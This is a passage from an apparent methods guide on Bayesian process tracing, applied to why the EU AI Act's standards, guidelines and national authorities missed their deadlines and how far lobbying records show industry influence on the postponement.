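The last column shows the common mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a newspaper reports the trade association's request, and the investigator enters the report as a third clue with the same probabilities as the second. "Both" rises to about 68%, and the total probability that industry played a part rises from 75% to 90%, though the investigator has learned nothing new. The investigator should estimate how probable the report was under each explanation, given that the association had already made the request. If newspapers would have covered the request whatever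 caused the delay, the report has about the same probability under all four explanations, and the results should not change.

Fairfield and Charman faced this problem in Chile, where a finance ministry official and the former president gave similar accounts of the reform. They counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence because the two men had probably discussed the matter and reached a shared view. Sources can overlap like this even if neither copied the other. A newspaper that had obtained the association's private strategy, however, would have supplied new evidence.

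### The order of work

The investigator should first establish what was delayed and when. Collier suggests starting with a narrative or a timeline. For a delayed rule, the timeline should include the original date, the first missed milestone, the first requests for staff and for more time, and the decision to move the date. Officials may make a decision weeks before they announce it, so the timeline should include both dates where possible. The investigator should also examine one delay at a time, because different people may be responsible for each.

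Next, before collecting the evidence, the investigator writes down each explanation and what it predicts. For example, if the regulator was short of staff, its earlier budget requests should mention the work it later failed to finish. Writing the predictions down makes it harder to decide afterwards that one had expected whatever turned up.

Not all methodologists think it is necessary to write predictions down first. Fairfield and Charman argue in *A Dialogue with the Data* that researchers do not need formal procedures to separate exploring evidence from testing explanations. Van Evera accepts that testing a theory on fresh evidence is a useful check on dishonesty, but considers it unworkable as a fixed rule because investigators nearly always know something about their data beforehand. But writing the predictions down takes little time and seems worthwhile on a subject where many investigators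 already favor one side.

Researchers should consider a good new explanation even if it was missing from their first list. Fairfield and Charman would add it and redo the calculation. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for evaluators of British higher education programmes, adds that the more someone alters an explanation to fit awkward evidence, the more important it is to test the new version on further evidence.

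The investigator should look as hard for evidence against a favoured explanation as for evidence supporting it, and should use different kinds of sources. After nine records of meetings with firms, a tenth will probably barely change the assessment, but a budget request might change it a lot.

The investigator then estimates how likely each clue would be under each explanation, gives a reason for each estimate, and groups clues that repeat one another. If the result depends on the order in which the clues are entered, there is a mistake.

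The estimates are partly guesswork, so the next step is to vary them. In the worked example, if legislators almost always choose the first of January, and so had a 0.4 chance of matching the association's request without any influence, "both" falls to 45% and capacity alone rises to 30%. If instead the estimates stay the same but a reader starts at 55% for capacity alone and 15% for each of the others, that reader ends at 46% for capacity alone and about 38% for "both". This reader and one who used the example's original starting percentages disagree about the most probable explanation, but they can agree that the clues tripled the odds of "both" against capacity alone.

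Finally, the investigator reports what would change the verdict. Proof that the association had copied its date from a government draft would mean the second clue no longer counted as evidence. Lack of capacity alone and both causes together would then be equally likely, at 37.5% each.

Few investigators will want to do all this for every clue. Fairfield and Charman's analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. They also warn that numbers can give vague judgements a false precision, and that a day or two of training is not enough to use the method well. They see more value in using it to locate a disagreement, because two people who have written down their numbers can see whether they differ over their starting views, the honesty of a source or the weight of one clue. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, thinks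 the logic also helps people who prefer to use it without explicit numbers.

### Common errors

The calculation requires explanations of which only one can be true, which analysts can easily mistake for a requirement that only one cause operated. Sherry Zaks (2017) pointed out that rival explanations can also be true together, and proposed special rules for such cases. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) that these rules lead to contradictions and that wording the explanations carefully solves the problem.

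They seem to be right about the wording. The four explanations in the worked example exclude one another, although one of them contains both causes. But the list soon gets long, since six causes that can combine freely give 64 possibilities. Bennett and colleagues recommend starting with simple explanations and adding complicated ones if the evidence requires them. Because shortages and lobbying so often occur together when rules are delayed, the list should include the explanation that both are causes from the start.

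Another error is to infer the cause from who benefits, as Carpenter and Moss complain. Postponing an expensive duty saves firms money under every explanation, so the saving shows little more than a motive. Van Evera sets out four questions about any explanation of a specific event:

- Does this kind of cause produce this kind of effect in general?
- Was the cause present in this case?
- Were the conditions it needs in place? (A dog bite cannot explain a case of rabies if the dog was not rabid.)
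- Did the steps between cause and effect happen?

Showing that firms had a motive to delay the rules doesn't answer any of these questions. Even proof of heavy lobbying answers only the second, because the firms may have lobbied people with no power to move the date, or the officials with that power may have already made up their minds.

People who study only delayed rules can easily overestimate the effect of lobbying. If firms lobbied against nine out of ten delayed rules and also against nine out of ten rules that started on time, the presence of lobbying does not distinguish the two groups. Van Evera nevertheless rejects the common advice never to select only cases with the outcome of interest. He accepts doing so if the normal situation is well known, if conditions vary greatly within each case, or if the records are rich enough for process tracing. An investigator can therefore explain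 one delayed law from its own records, but cannot learn from it how often lobbying succeeds.

Stated reasons need similar care. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "source S stated X" and asking how probable the statement would be under each explanation. Officials who were short of staff would say so, but officials who had given way to firms would have good reason to say the same thing, so their statement does little to separate the two explanations. A lobbyist's boast of having won a delay is also weak evidence, because the lobbyist would have reason to make it under either explanation. A statement that embarrasses the speaker, such as a regulator's admission that its guidance had been ready for months, is usually more informative.

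Finally, people conclude that industry had no influence because they find no record of it, even where influence would probably have left none. Van Evera gives the example of the Spanish-American War of 1898, which some historians attribute to a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted the Philippines. Sceptics note that the leaders' diaries, letters and official archives contain no mention of one, and believers reply that good conspirators leave no records.

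Whether lobbying leaves a record depends partly on the law. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that firms did or did not influence a decision, and then finds no record of contact. Where officials must publish their meetings, the chance of finding no record might be 0.1 if firms influenced the decision and 0.8 if they did not. The probability of influence then drops from 50% to 11%. Where disclosure is not required, the chances might be 0.8 and 0.95, and the probability drops only to 46%.

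### "Contributed to" and "would not have happened without"

Even strong evidence that both lack of capacity and industry influence delayed a rule leaves open whether the rule would have started on time without industry pressure. Industry contributed to the delay if its pressure made the delay more likely, longer or broader. Saying that the delay would not have happened without that pressure is a stronger claim.

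Bennett and colleagues distinguish causes that contribute independently from causes that work only in combination. Officials might have resisted the firms if the guidance had been finished, and might have managed without the guidance if the firms had not complained. In that case, removing either cause would have prevented the delay. Alternatively, the guidance might have been so late that officials would have postponed the rule even if the firms had not complained, and the firms might have had enough political support to win a postponement even if the guidance had been ready. Then either cause was enough by itself, and preventing the delay would have required removing both.

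In the worked example, the probability that industry contributed to the delay is 75%, the sum of "influence alone" and "both". To find the probability that the delay would not have happened without industry, the investigator has to subtract the cases of "both" in which the shortage would have been enough by itself. If those cases make up half of the 56% for "both", and the two clues are equally probable in either half, about 47% remains. A headline saying that industry "caused" the delay could refer to either figure.

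Different parts of the same delay may also have different causes. Suppose a regulator needed six more months and the legislature, after pressure from firms, gave it two years. The first six months of delay would have happened without that pressure, but the other eighteen might not have.

The political scientist Keith Dowding observes that evidence about the cause of a single event always involves claims about what would otherwise have happened. Van Evera cautions that such claims can clarify an explanation but are not data. Someone who says that officials would have kept to the rule's start date without lobbying therefore needs evidence of what those officials were doing before the lobbying began, such as a draft decision to start on time, or of what similar officials did where firms did not lobby.

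## Reading the record of missed deadlines

Officials usually explain a delay after it has happened. Evidence from before anyone needed an excuse is generally more reliable, and much of it consists of dates, budgets and drafts. A deadline record adds that evidence to the timeline of a single promise:

- the date, who chose it, and whether the people who had to do the work accepted it;
- when the responsible body first warned that it would be late, in private and in public;
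- how many people and how much money it had for this particular task;
- what it asked for, and what it received;
- what it did to catch up, and when it began;
- when it finished, or what was still missing at the last check.

The gaps between these entries are often more informative than the entries. A body probably wanted to meet the date if it warned of trouble a year ahead, asked for help and changed how it worked. It may not have wanted to if it knew for a year and changed nothing until somebody suggested a postponement, although badly overstretched organisations also tend to put off reorganising themselves. An office's total size is a poor guide to whether the late task was short of staff, because the office may employ 150 people and have five working on that task.

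Routine progress reports are a good place to look for the first warning of a missed deadline. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its request for the AI Act standards obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months. These reports are likely to contain earlier and franker warnings than the two bodies' statements to the press.

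### Short of staff, or told to wait

One record rarely shows whether extra staff would have made a difference. An investigator needs many decisions by the same organisation, some made when it was well staffed and some when it was not. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) covers more than 22,000 reviews of US federal regulations by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules.

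Reviews at OIRA, which many people regard as the president's political instrument, took longer when the office was understaffed and overworked. Political factors also affected the length of reviews, but low capacity made it harder for presidents to speed up the rules they cared about most.

That result suggests judging other delays by whether the work that the leadership wanted quickly also ran late. If it did, a shortage of capacity is the more likely cause. If only the unwelcome work was late, somebody probably chose the order. Like Bednar's research, the study by Bolton and colleagues concerns presidents rather than companies.

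The same office also provides an example of deliberate delay. The Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* describes a Washington Post investigation into rules that the White House held back before the 2012 election. The newspaper cited seven current and former administration officials, who described politically motivated delays of up to a year to rules on health insurance, water protection, industrial pollution and workers' exposure to silica dust.

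OIRA's reviews averaged 51 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013, according to a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that works to improve administrative procedure. The number of reviews that exceeded the 90-day limit rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012.

A shortage of reviewers could have produced the same figures. The report's interviews distinguish between the two explanations, and they also revealed a problem with the figures. Senior officials from 11 departments and agencies spoke anonymously, and some said they needed OIRA's permission before they could submit a rule. The 90-day clock had not started while they waited. OIRA approved some major rules within a day or two of receiving them, which suggests that the real review had already taken place. A deadline record should therefore note when work on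 a task began as well as when the official clock started.

Averages of completed reviews can also mislead because they leave out unfinished ones. Suppose that an office finishes nine reviews in 50 days each and holds a tenth for a year. While it holds the tenth, its average is 50 days. When it finally releases the rule, the average jumps to 81.5 days, although the office has just stopped delaying. This may explain part of the rise in early 2013, after the election. An investigator should count unfinished reviews and their age alongside finished ones.

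### The AI Act's standards from 2023 to 2026

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The EU did not publish the final text until July 2024, so the committee, JTC 21, spent 14 of its 23 months working towards a law that could still change.

In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the European Commission, they found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. So the Commission knew at least two months before the deadline that the drafts had serious gaps. The public learned of the delay in mid-April, when Euronews reported that the standards bodies were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

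The Commission replaced its request in June 2025, after the first deadline had passed. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the new deadline as August 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation that the committee's secretariat prepared for national officials, gives August 2026. If the new deadline was August 2025, the standards bodies had about two months to finish work that they had already said would run into 2026. Missing that deadline would be very weak evidence of poor performance, and counting it as a second missed deadline would make them look worse than they were. Whichever date is correct, the committee was late with most of the standards.

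The same September 2025 presentation forecast that the first mature drafts would be ready for public consultation by the end of that year and the first finished standards in the second half of 2026. The secretariat said it had already shortened administrative steps and assigned more resources to the work.

In October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC went further, with measures described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the public enquiry went well, the standards bodies could skip the formal vote and leave remaining comments for the next version. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

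*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. People whose employers pay them to attend are also more likely to count as "already active", so a measure meant to address a lack of capacity could have given large companies more influence. CEN and CENELEC replied that the public enquiry remained open to everyone and that they had consulted the bodies representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups.

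The first standard came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management, meaning the procedures and documentation a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). If the high-risk rules had applied from 2 August as first planned, companies would have had no cited standard to follow on that day.

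A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service reported that all the other standards were still in development, with ten weeks left to meet the boards' target. The unfinished standards include those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to a list by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The draft on logging had reached public enquiry only that spring (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

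This record suggests that the standards bodies were more likely unable to meet their deadline than unwilling. They said in April 2025 that they would be late, changed their procedures within six months despite opposition from their own experts, and produced the first standard within the period they had forecast. The record reflects less well on the Commission, which had reviewed the drafts in February 2025 but was still only "considering" alternatives when it answered the Ombudsman, whose inquiry opened that September.

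The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications", its own technical rules, where standards are missing. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. This is weak evidence of unwillingness, because common specifications would have needed much of the same technical groundwork. The Commission did choose an easier stopgap. In its December presentation *Omnibus VII* (2025), it said it was preparing guidelines to stand in for the most delayed standards, work it could have started ten months earlier.

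### What slowed the committee

The novelty of AI is the least disputed cause of delay. A useful technical standard needs tests that give similar results in different laboratories. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* explains why this is difficult for AI. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. Engineers can make results repeatable by fixing the software, hardware and random settings, but systems in everyday use often run under other conditions. Bias also depends so heavily on context that no single score can measure it.

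If novelty was the main problem, standards about procedures should have been ready before standards about measurement. That has been true so far, although one finished standard is a very small sample. That standard concerns quality management, while the emergency measures focused on trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

A shortage of expert time also slowed the work. *Bias baked in*, an early 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, is based partly on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. It reports that experts typically pay their own travel and hotel costs. One expert from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to documents. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), also draws on interviews with committee experts. Gornet reports that large companies could afford to send teams, while academics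 and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights also confused technical specialists, Gornet adds, who were under pressure to deliver good standards on time.

But the committee had plenty of members. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and the largest committee structure anyone in the field had seen. The experts argued about working methods and who could participate. One difficulty the secretariat listed was the arrival of many people who had never drafted a standard.

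The committee seems to have lacked experienced drafters with time to spare. Paying for more members would not necessarily have helped, since each newcomer has to learn the procedure and is another person to convince. The shortage is not unique to AI. The Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025) mentions a shrinking pool of technical experts among the weaknesses of the whole European standardization system.

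The timetable was probably unrealistic from the start. The European Commission based its first request on the proposed law and did not replace it until 11 months after the final Act appeared. In December 2025 it conceded to national officials that the original timeline "did not match the time required". That admission also supported the Commission's argument for a more flexible starting date, so it is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier.

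Other European standards have also run late. Smith points out that revising a cement standard took more than a decade, which frustrated the cement industry. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, and nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments. Both industries wanted the standards, so industry opposition is unlikely to explain these delays. But Smith was looking for examples of delay. A fairer comparison would count how many of the standards the Commission requested in a given period arrived on time.

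The clearest case of companies slowing the committee down concerns quality management. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed hard for the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard. The Commission ruled it unsuitable. The standard addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

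A year would account for most of the 14 months by which the quality management standard missed its original deadline. In that case, industry pressure helped create the shortfall, at least for this standard. That pressure does not explain why the other standards are even later, because the one companies fought over was finished first.

The companies may not have been trying to delay anything. Adopting a ready-made standard would have been quicker if it had been suitable. At the time, the Act's starting date looked firm, so late standards could have left companies with legal duties and little guidance. This changed once a postponement became realistic, because companies could then use the unfinished standards to argue for more time. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were stalling to keep the work at the international level, where they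 dominate. Proving that would take more specific evidence, such as an internal company message or a series of objections that the same companies dropped once the date had moved.

### Who sits on the committee

People outside the standards bodies cannot easily check how much influence companies have. The committee does not publish its minutes or membership list, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 people, most of them found on LinkedIn, where they or others had described them as members. A few came from conference pages and similar sources.

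| Affiliation | People | Share of those identified |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or not stated | 29 | 20% |

The headline finding, that 55 per cent of the identified members represent corporations or consultancies, depends on counting consultants as industry representatives. That is defensible because consultants do not have to disclose whom they represent, but some may work for public bodies or small firms.

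The sample is also incomplete. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200 and none of the missing 57 came from a company or consultancy, the industry share would fall to 39 per cent. If all 57 did, it would rise to about 68 per cent. Consultants may well be more likely to mention their membership online, since they can use it to attract clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions it.

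In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and called this a natural feature of highly technical work. But in its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

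The membership may have changed in between, or the questionnaire may have counted self-employed consultants as independents. The people who answered may also have differed from those who did not. According to the same reply, the Commission holds no official statistics on the matter, and the membership list it can see does not show members' employers.

Even an accurate headcount would be only a rough guide to influence. A staff member on one national AI standards committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A multinational can also join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. The national bodies vote on the drafts, but the EU-funded organisations representing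 consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups do not. However, the organisation for small firms leads the working group on risk management and quality management, so large companies do not control every important position.

The committee's composition is therefore good evidence that companies had access and could slow the work down, but only weak evidence that they did. Minutes showing who objected to which drafts, and for how long, would be much stronger evidence. After Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision from 25 November, found no maladministration by the Commission but urged it to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The decision concerned the Commission's oversight of the process, so it does not settle whether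 companies caused the delay.

### The code, the national authorities and the guidelines

The Act also set deadlines for other preparations, each handled by different people. Comparing them helps show how much of the standards' delay came from the subject and how much from the procedure.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI was due on 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties it supports began to apply. Like the standards committee, its drafters faced a new subject and many participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in taking part. The group complained that model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs without others present.

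But the code's drafters did not need the agreement of national standards bodies, and they finished within weeks of their deadline. Much of the standards' delay may therefore come from the way Europe makes standards. The comparison is imperfect, because a voluntary code does not have to be as precise as a standard with legal effect.

Each of the 27 member states had to designate its own national authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points still covered only eight countries. Some of the missing governments may have chosen an authority without yet notifying anyone. Even so, most governments were at least seven months late with part of this requirement.

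One explanation is unlikely to cover all the missed deadlines. Lack of capacity would be a good general explanation if countries with efficient administrations were on time and those with weaker ones were late, as research on compliance with EU law suggests. If a well-resourced government was late, it would need a separate record of dates, starting with when it sent the necessary bill to parliament. The AI Omnibus has since relaxed a related duty by moving the deadline for member states to open a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision, from August 2026 to August 2027.

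The Commission also missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on what counts as high-risk. Lack of capacity is a less convincing explanation here than for the standards, because the Commission writes such guidelines itself, without a committee of volunteers or a vote by national bodies, and had known the deadline since 2024.

The Commission had one legitimate reason to wait, which was that guidelines published in February might have needed correcting within months. Parliament and the Council were considering amendments to the high-risk rules, and later narrowed the definition of a safety component. However, much of what counts as high-risk was not in dispute, and the Commission could have published guidance on those parts first.

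### Staff at the AI Office

For these tasks, the useful figure is the number of AI Office staff who worked on them. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the standards committee. The five most active came from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. They attended plenary, working-group and task-group meetings, explained the law to the experts and commented on drafts. Their unit also supervises how the Act is put into practice, so the same few people probably had to divide their time between the standards, the guidelines and questions from national governments. Staff timesheets or internal work plans could confirm this.

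The Commission's best-known staffing estimate, presented in December 2025, is that the AI Office would need 53 extra posts for its proposed new supervisory role, while member states would need 117 between them to do the same work. This comparison doesn't show whether a lack of staff caused the missed deadlines.

The institution that would gain power from centralising supervision uses these figures to argue for it. They may still be right, since 27 authorities would each need someone who understands the same few models. But they concern future work and don't show whether the AI Office was short of staff when the standards and guidelines fell behind. The national figure averages just over four posts per country. For a large member state, that seems too small an expense to explain a long delay, though the estimate covers only part of national authorities' work.

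### Which delays came before the campaign

Companies' public campaign to pause the Act gathered strength in the summer of 2025. It can't explain why earlier delays began, although it may have prolonged them.

| Task | Due | First clear sign of lateness | Began before the campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk standards | April 2025 | February 2025, when the Commission reviewed the drafts | Yes |
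| General-purpose AI code | 2 May 2025 | The missed date | Yes |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Varies by country | Probably, in many countries |
| Guidelines on what is high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The missed date | No sign that it did |

The order of events is strong evidence that the campaign did not cause the standards' original delay. It does not rule out earlier pressure inside the committee, where the argument over the international standard took place before the end of 2024. The code also missed its deadline before the campaign, but model providers had helped draft it from the start and had opportunities to ask for more time.

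Delays in setting up national authorities are harder to attribute to either cause. The deadline fell during the campaign, but setting up an authority usually takes legislation, and a government with no bill in parliament by the spring of 2025 was already likely to be late. By March 2026 the incentives had changed, because the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. A finance ministry could reasonably question paying for inspectors who would have less to inspect. A country that missed the August deadline for lack of staff may therefore have still been late in March because it saw no need to hurry.

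Of the tasks on this list, only the guidelines were due after the proposal to postpone. Officials may have fallen behind because they had too much to do, because they were waiting for the amended text, or because nobody senior still treated February as a real deadline. The public dates fit all three explanations. An internal timetable from before November 2025 would help to distinguish between them. If it showed the guidelines on course for February, the decision to seek a postponement would be the most likely reason for the delay, and the next step would be to find out what led to that decision. If it showed them already months behind, the shortage of staff would be a better explanation.

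## Reading lobbying records

At some point before November 2025, the Commission decided to seek a postponement of the high-risk rules. Lobbying records are an obvious place to look for the reason, and the EU has many of them because it keeps a register of lobbyists and expects senior officials to publish their meetings. Most of these records show who made contact and what they wanted, but not whether the contact changed anything.

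### What the records leave out

Spending registers list what organisations say they spend on lobbying in a year. In their January 2026 analysis, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023, a rise of about a third in two years. Companies evidently thought lobbying the EU was worth spending more on. But the total covers everything the industry lobbied about, including privacy and competition, so outsiders cannot tell how much went on the AI Act. Registers also omit lobbyists who never sign up. In 2015, 14 of the world's 20 biggest law firms had Brussels offices but did not appear in the register, according to Transparency International's *Lobby meetings with EU policy-makers dominated by corporate interests*.

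The Commission's meeting logs have become more complete. Until December 2024, only Commissioners, their cabinets (personal advisers) and directors-general had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Commission then extended the duty to all managers, about 1,100 more officials, according to Transparency International EU's *New data more corporate access*. Staff below that level still don't have to publish their meetings, as Euronews (2026) notes, and they probably do much of the drafting. A typical entry gives a date, some names and a subject, but not what anyone asked for.

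Consultation submissions are better in that respect, since firms state their requests in their own words on a known date. But they leave out people without the time or money to write one. The Commission's call for evidence on its digital simplification package, which included the AI Omnibus, ran for four weeks from 16 September 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counts 512 replies, 35.9 per cent of them from business associations, 27.2 per cent from companies and 9.4 per cent from NGOs. The proposal came out five weeks after the call closed, so officials had probably made some of the important choices before they read the replies.

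Position papers are partly negotiating documents. A firm that hopes for a one-year delay may ask for two, and the reasons it gives may be sincere or merely convenient. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence, and that similar calls could stall AI rules. "Wait for the standards" is a similar argument, but the standards really were missing, so this history justifies little more than suspicion.

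Documents that officials release on request may be the most valuable source because they can include drafts and minutes, but they tend to arrive late. On 16 October 2025 Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission who had attended five "reality check" workshops on the simplification package. The Commission had 15 working days to answer, then extended the deadline to 27 November, eight days after the proposal was expected. Vranken objected that he had asked only for a list of attendees and their affiliations, and the Commission later replied with four attachments.

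Interviews can uncover influence that nobody wrote down. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, nine the management of information, seven the high status of people in the industry, and seven the media. Of these channels, only advocacy would regularly leave an entry in a register or a meeting log.

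Those numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often it worked. Small samples also limit what interviews can show. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) draws on 15 interviews and a 15-person focus group, whose members the researchers picked to cover a broad range of views on the AI Act. This method is good for collecting arguments but doesn't show how common each one is.

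### Counting access

To measure access, an investigator chooses a set of officials and a period, sorts the officials' meetings by type of organisation, and compares the shares. The results depend heavily on which officials are chosen. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with NGOs. The EEB (2026), a federation of environmental groups, gives more precise figures that cover only members of Commissioners' cabinets, who held 40 per cent of their meetings with companies and 29 per cent with business associations.

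Business accounted for 84 per cent of meetings held by the 13 Commissioners involved in simplification, and civil society for 7.8 per cent, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). Valdis Dombrovskis, who leads on simplification, met business groups in 182 of his 184 meetings.

None of these figures is specific to the AI Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory research reported by Euronews, the metals, nuclear and car industries dominated the meetings, and the steel association EUROFER had the most, with 39.

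Firms may get most of the meetings with officials because many more firms than NGOs asked for them, so a high share doesn't by itself show favouritism. Suppose 800 firms and 100 NGOs each request a meeting. If officials accept half the requests from each group, firms get 89 per cent of the meetings without being favoured. Logs omit refused requests, so nobody can use them to compare the two groups' acceptance rates.

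Looking at trends avoids part of this problem. In 2025, company meetings with cabinet members reached their highest level since records began in 2014, according to a news report quoted in LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026). The wider disclosure rule cannot explain the rise, because cabinets already had to publish their meetings. But a new Commission had just taken office and was rewriting several laws at once, which would have attracted lobbyists even if officials ignored them.

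The reality check on the AI Act, a two-and-a-half-hour online meeting on 16 September 2025, is more relevant to the delay. The European Commission reports that it selected ten participants from individual companies, that one participant spoke for a business association, and that it invited two civil society organisations. Vranken told Soares that there were 11 or 12 participants, including only one civil society organisation. Both accounts could be right if one of the invited organisations didn't attend.

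The imbalance was deliberate, since the Commission defines reality checks as meetings with businesses to which it may invite others. Soares also cites a complaint by the two campaign groups that the organisers of one reality check polled attendees on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". Companies asked that question are likely to list rules they want cut. But the Commission's summary of the AI Act session mentions complaints about costs and missing standards but no request for a later date.

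The official case for the delay also relied on firms' estimates. The estimated saving of €68 million to €204 million a year is based on a September 2025 survey in which the Commission asked companies in the AI Pact how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards. A fifth expected an increase of more than 80 per cent, 13.33 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, and 26.67 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The rest gave no figure. Only 44 companies took part, and the percentages imply that either 15 or 30 of them answered this question.

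The Commission derived an average increase of 34 per cent from these answers. Taking the middle of each range, counting "more than 80" as 80, and counting the firms that gave no figure as expecting no increase gives the same number. So the Commission does not seem to have exaggerated what firms told it, but it relied on a handful of companies that stood to gain from a high estimate.

### Preference attainment

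Preference attainment measures influence by comparing what a group asked for with what officials decided. The investigator records each group's position before the decision, places the possible outcomes on a scale, and measures how close the result came to each position. The AI Act's original starting dates were August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI inside products.

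| Who | What they asked for or decided | Comparison with the final law |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe, autumn 2025 | Delay the Act until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards are available | Fixed dates, and only for the high-risk rules |
| DIGITALEUROPE, autumn 2025 | Delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after the standards are published | Fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready |
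| Bitkom, the German digital association | 24 more months | 8 months less for stand-alone systems, 12 less for products |
| Meta, autumn 2025 | Pause the Act's implementation and enforcement, then reform it | No general pause |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Six months (stand-alone) or 12 months (products) after a decision that support is ready, with backstop dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | The backstop dates became the starting dates |
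| Final law, June 2026 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 16 and 12 months later than the original dates |

Bitkom's request is the easiest to score. On a scale from no delay to a delay of 24 months, the calculation is:

attainment = 1 − |outcome − request| ÷ 24

For stand-alone systems the delay was 16 months, so Bitkom scores 1 − 8/24, or 67 per cent. A group that wanted no delay scores 33 per cent.

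The other two associations asked for 12 months after the standards come out, so their success depends on when that happens. If the standards come out in December 2026, the associations' deadline would be December 2027, the same as the law's date for stand-alone systems. If they come out in June 2027, it would be June 2028, six months later than the law's.

The score for CCIA also depends on which of its requests the investigator uses. CCIA asked for a formula in the autumn, but Niestadt reports that it later asked for the fixed dates that Parliament and the Council adopted. Measured against the later request, CCIA got everything it wanted. But those dates were already in the Commission's proposal as backstops, so the match is poor evidence that CCIA influenced the choice. Its preference for fixed dates over the Commission's flexible start is more interesting, because the Commission's version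 could have started the stand-alone rules in the middle of 2027 if the standards had been ready in December 2026.

A high score can be due to luck, because the scale doesn't measure what officials would have done without lobbying. Suppose officials would have chosen a 12-month delay because of missing standards alone. Bitkom would have scored 50 per cent without doing anything, and lobbying by all the firms together would account for at most four of the 16 months. If officials would have chosen 16 months anyway, lobbying accounts for none of the delay.

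Comparing many decisions reduces the role of luck. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that about 60 per cent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than five per cent of the difference between success and failure, and defenders of existing policy had a strong advantage. In the EU case, those who wanted the rules to start on time had that advantage, because the old date would have stood if legislators had not acted. Supporters of the old date still lost, which suggests that support for the delay went well beyond a few companies.

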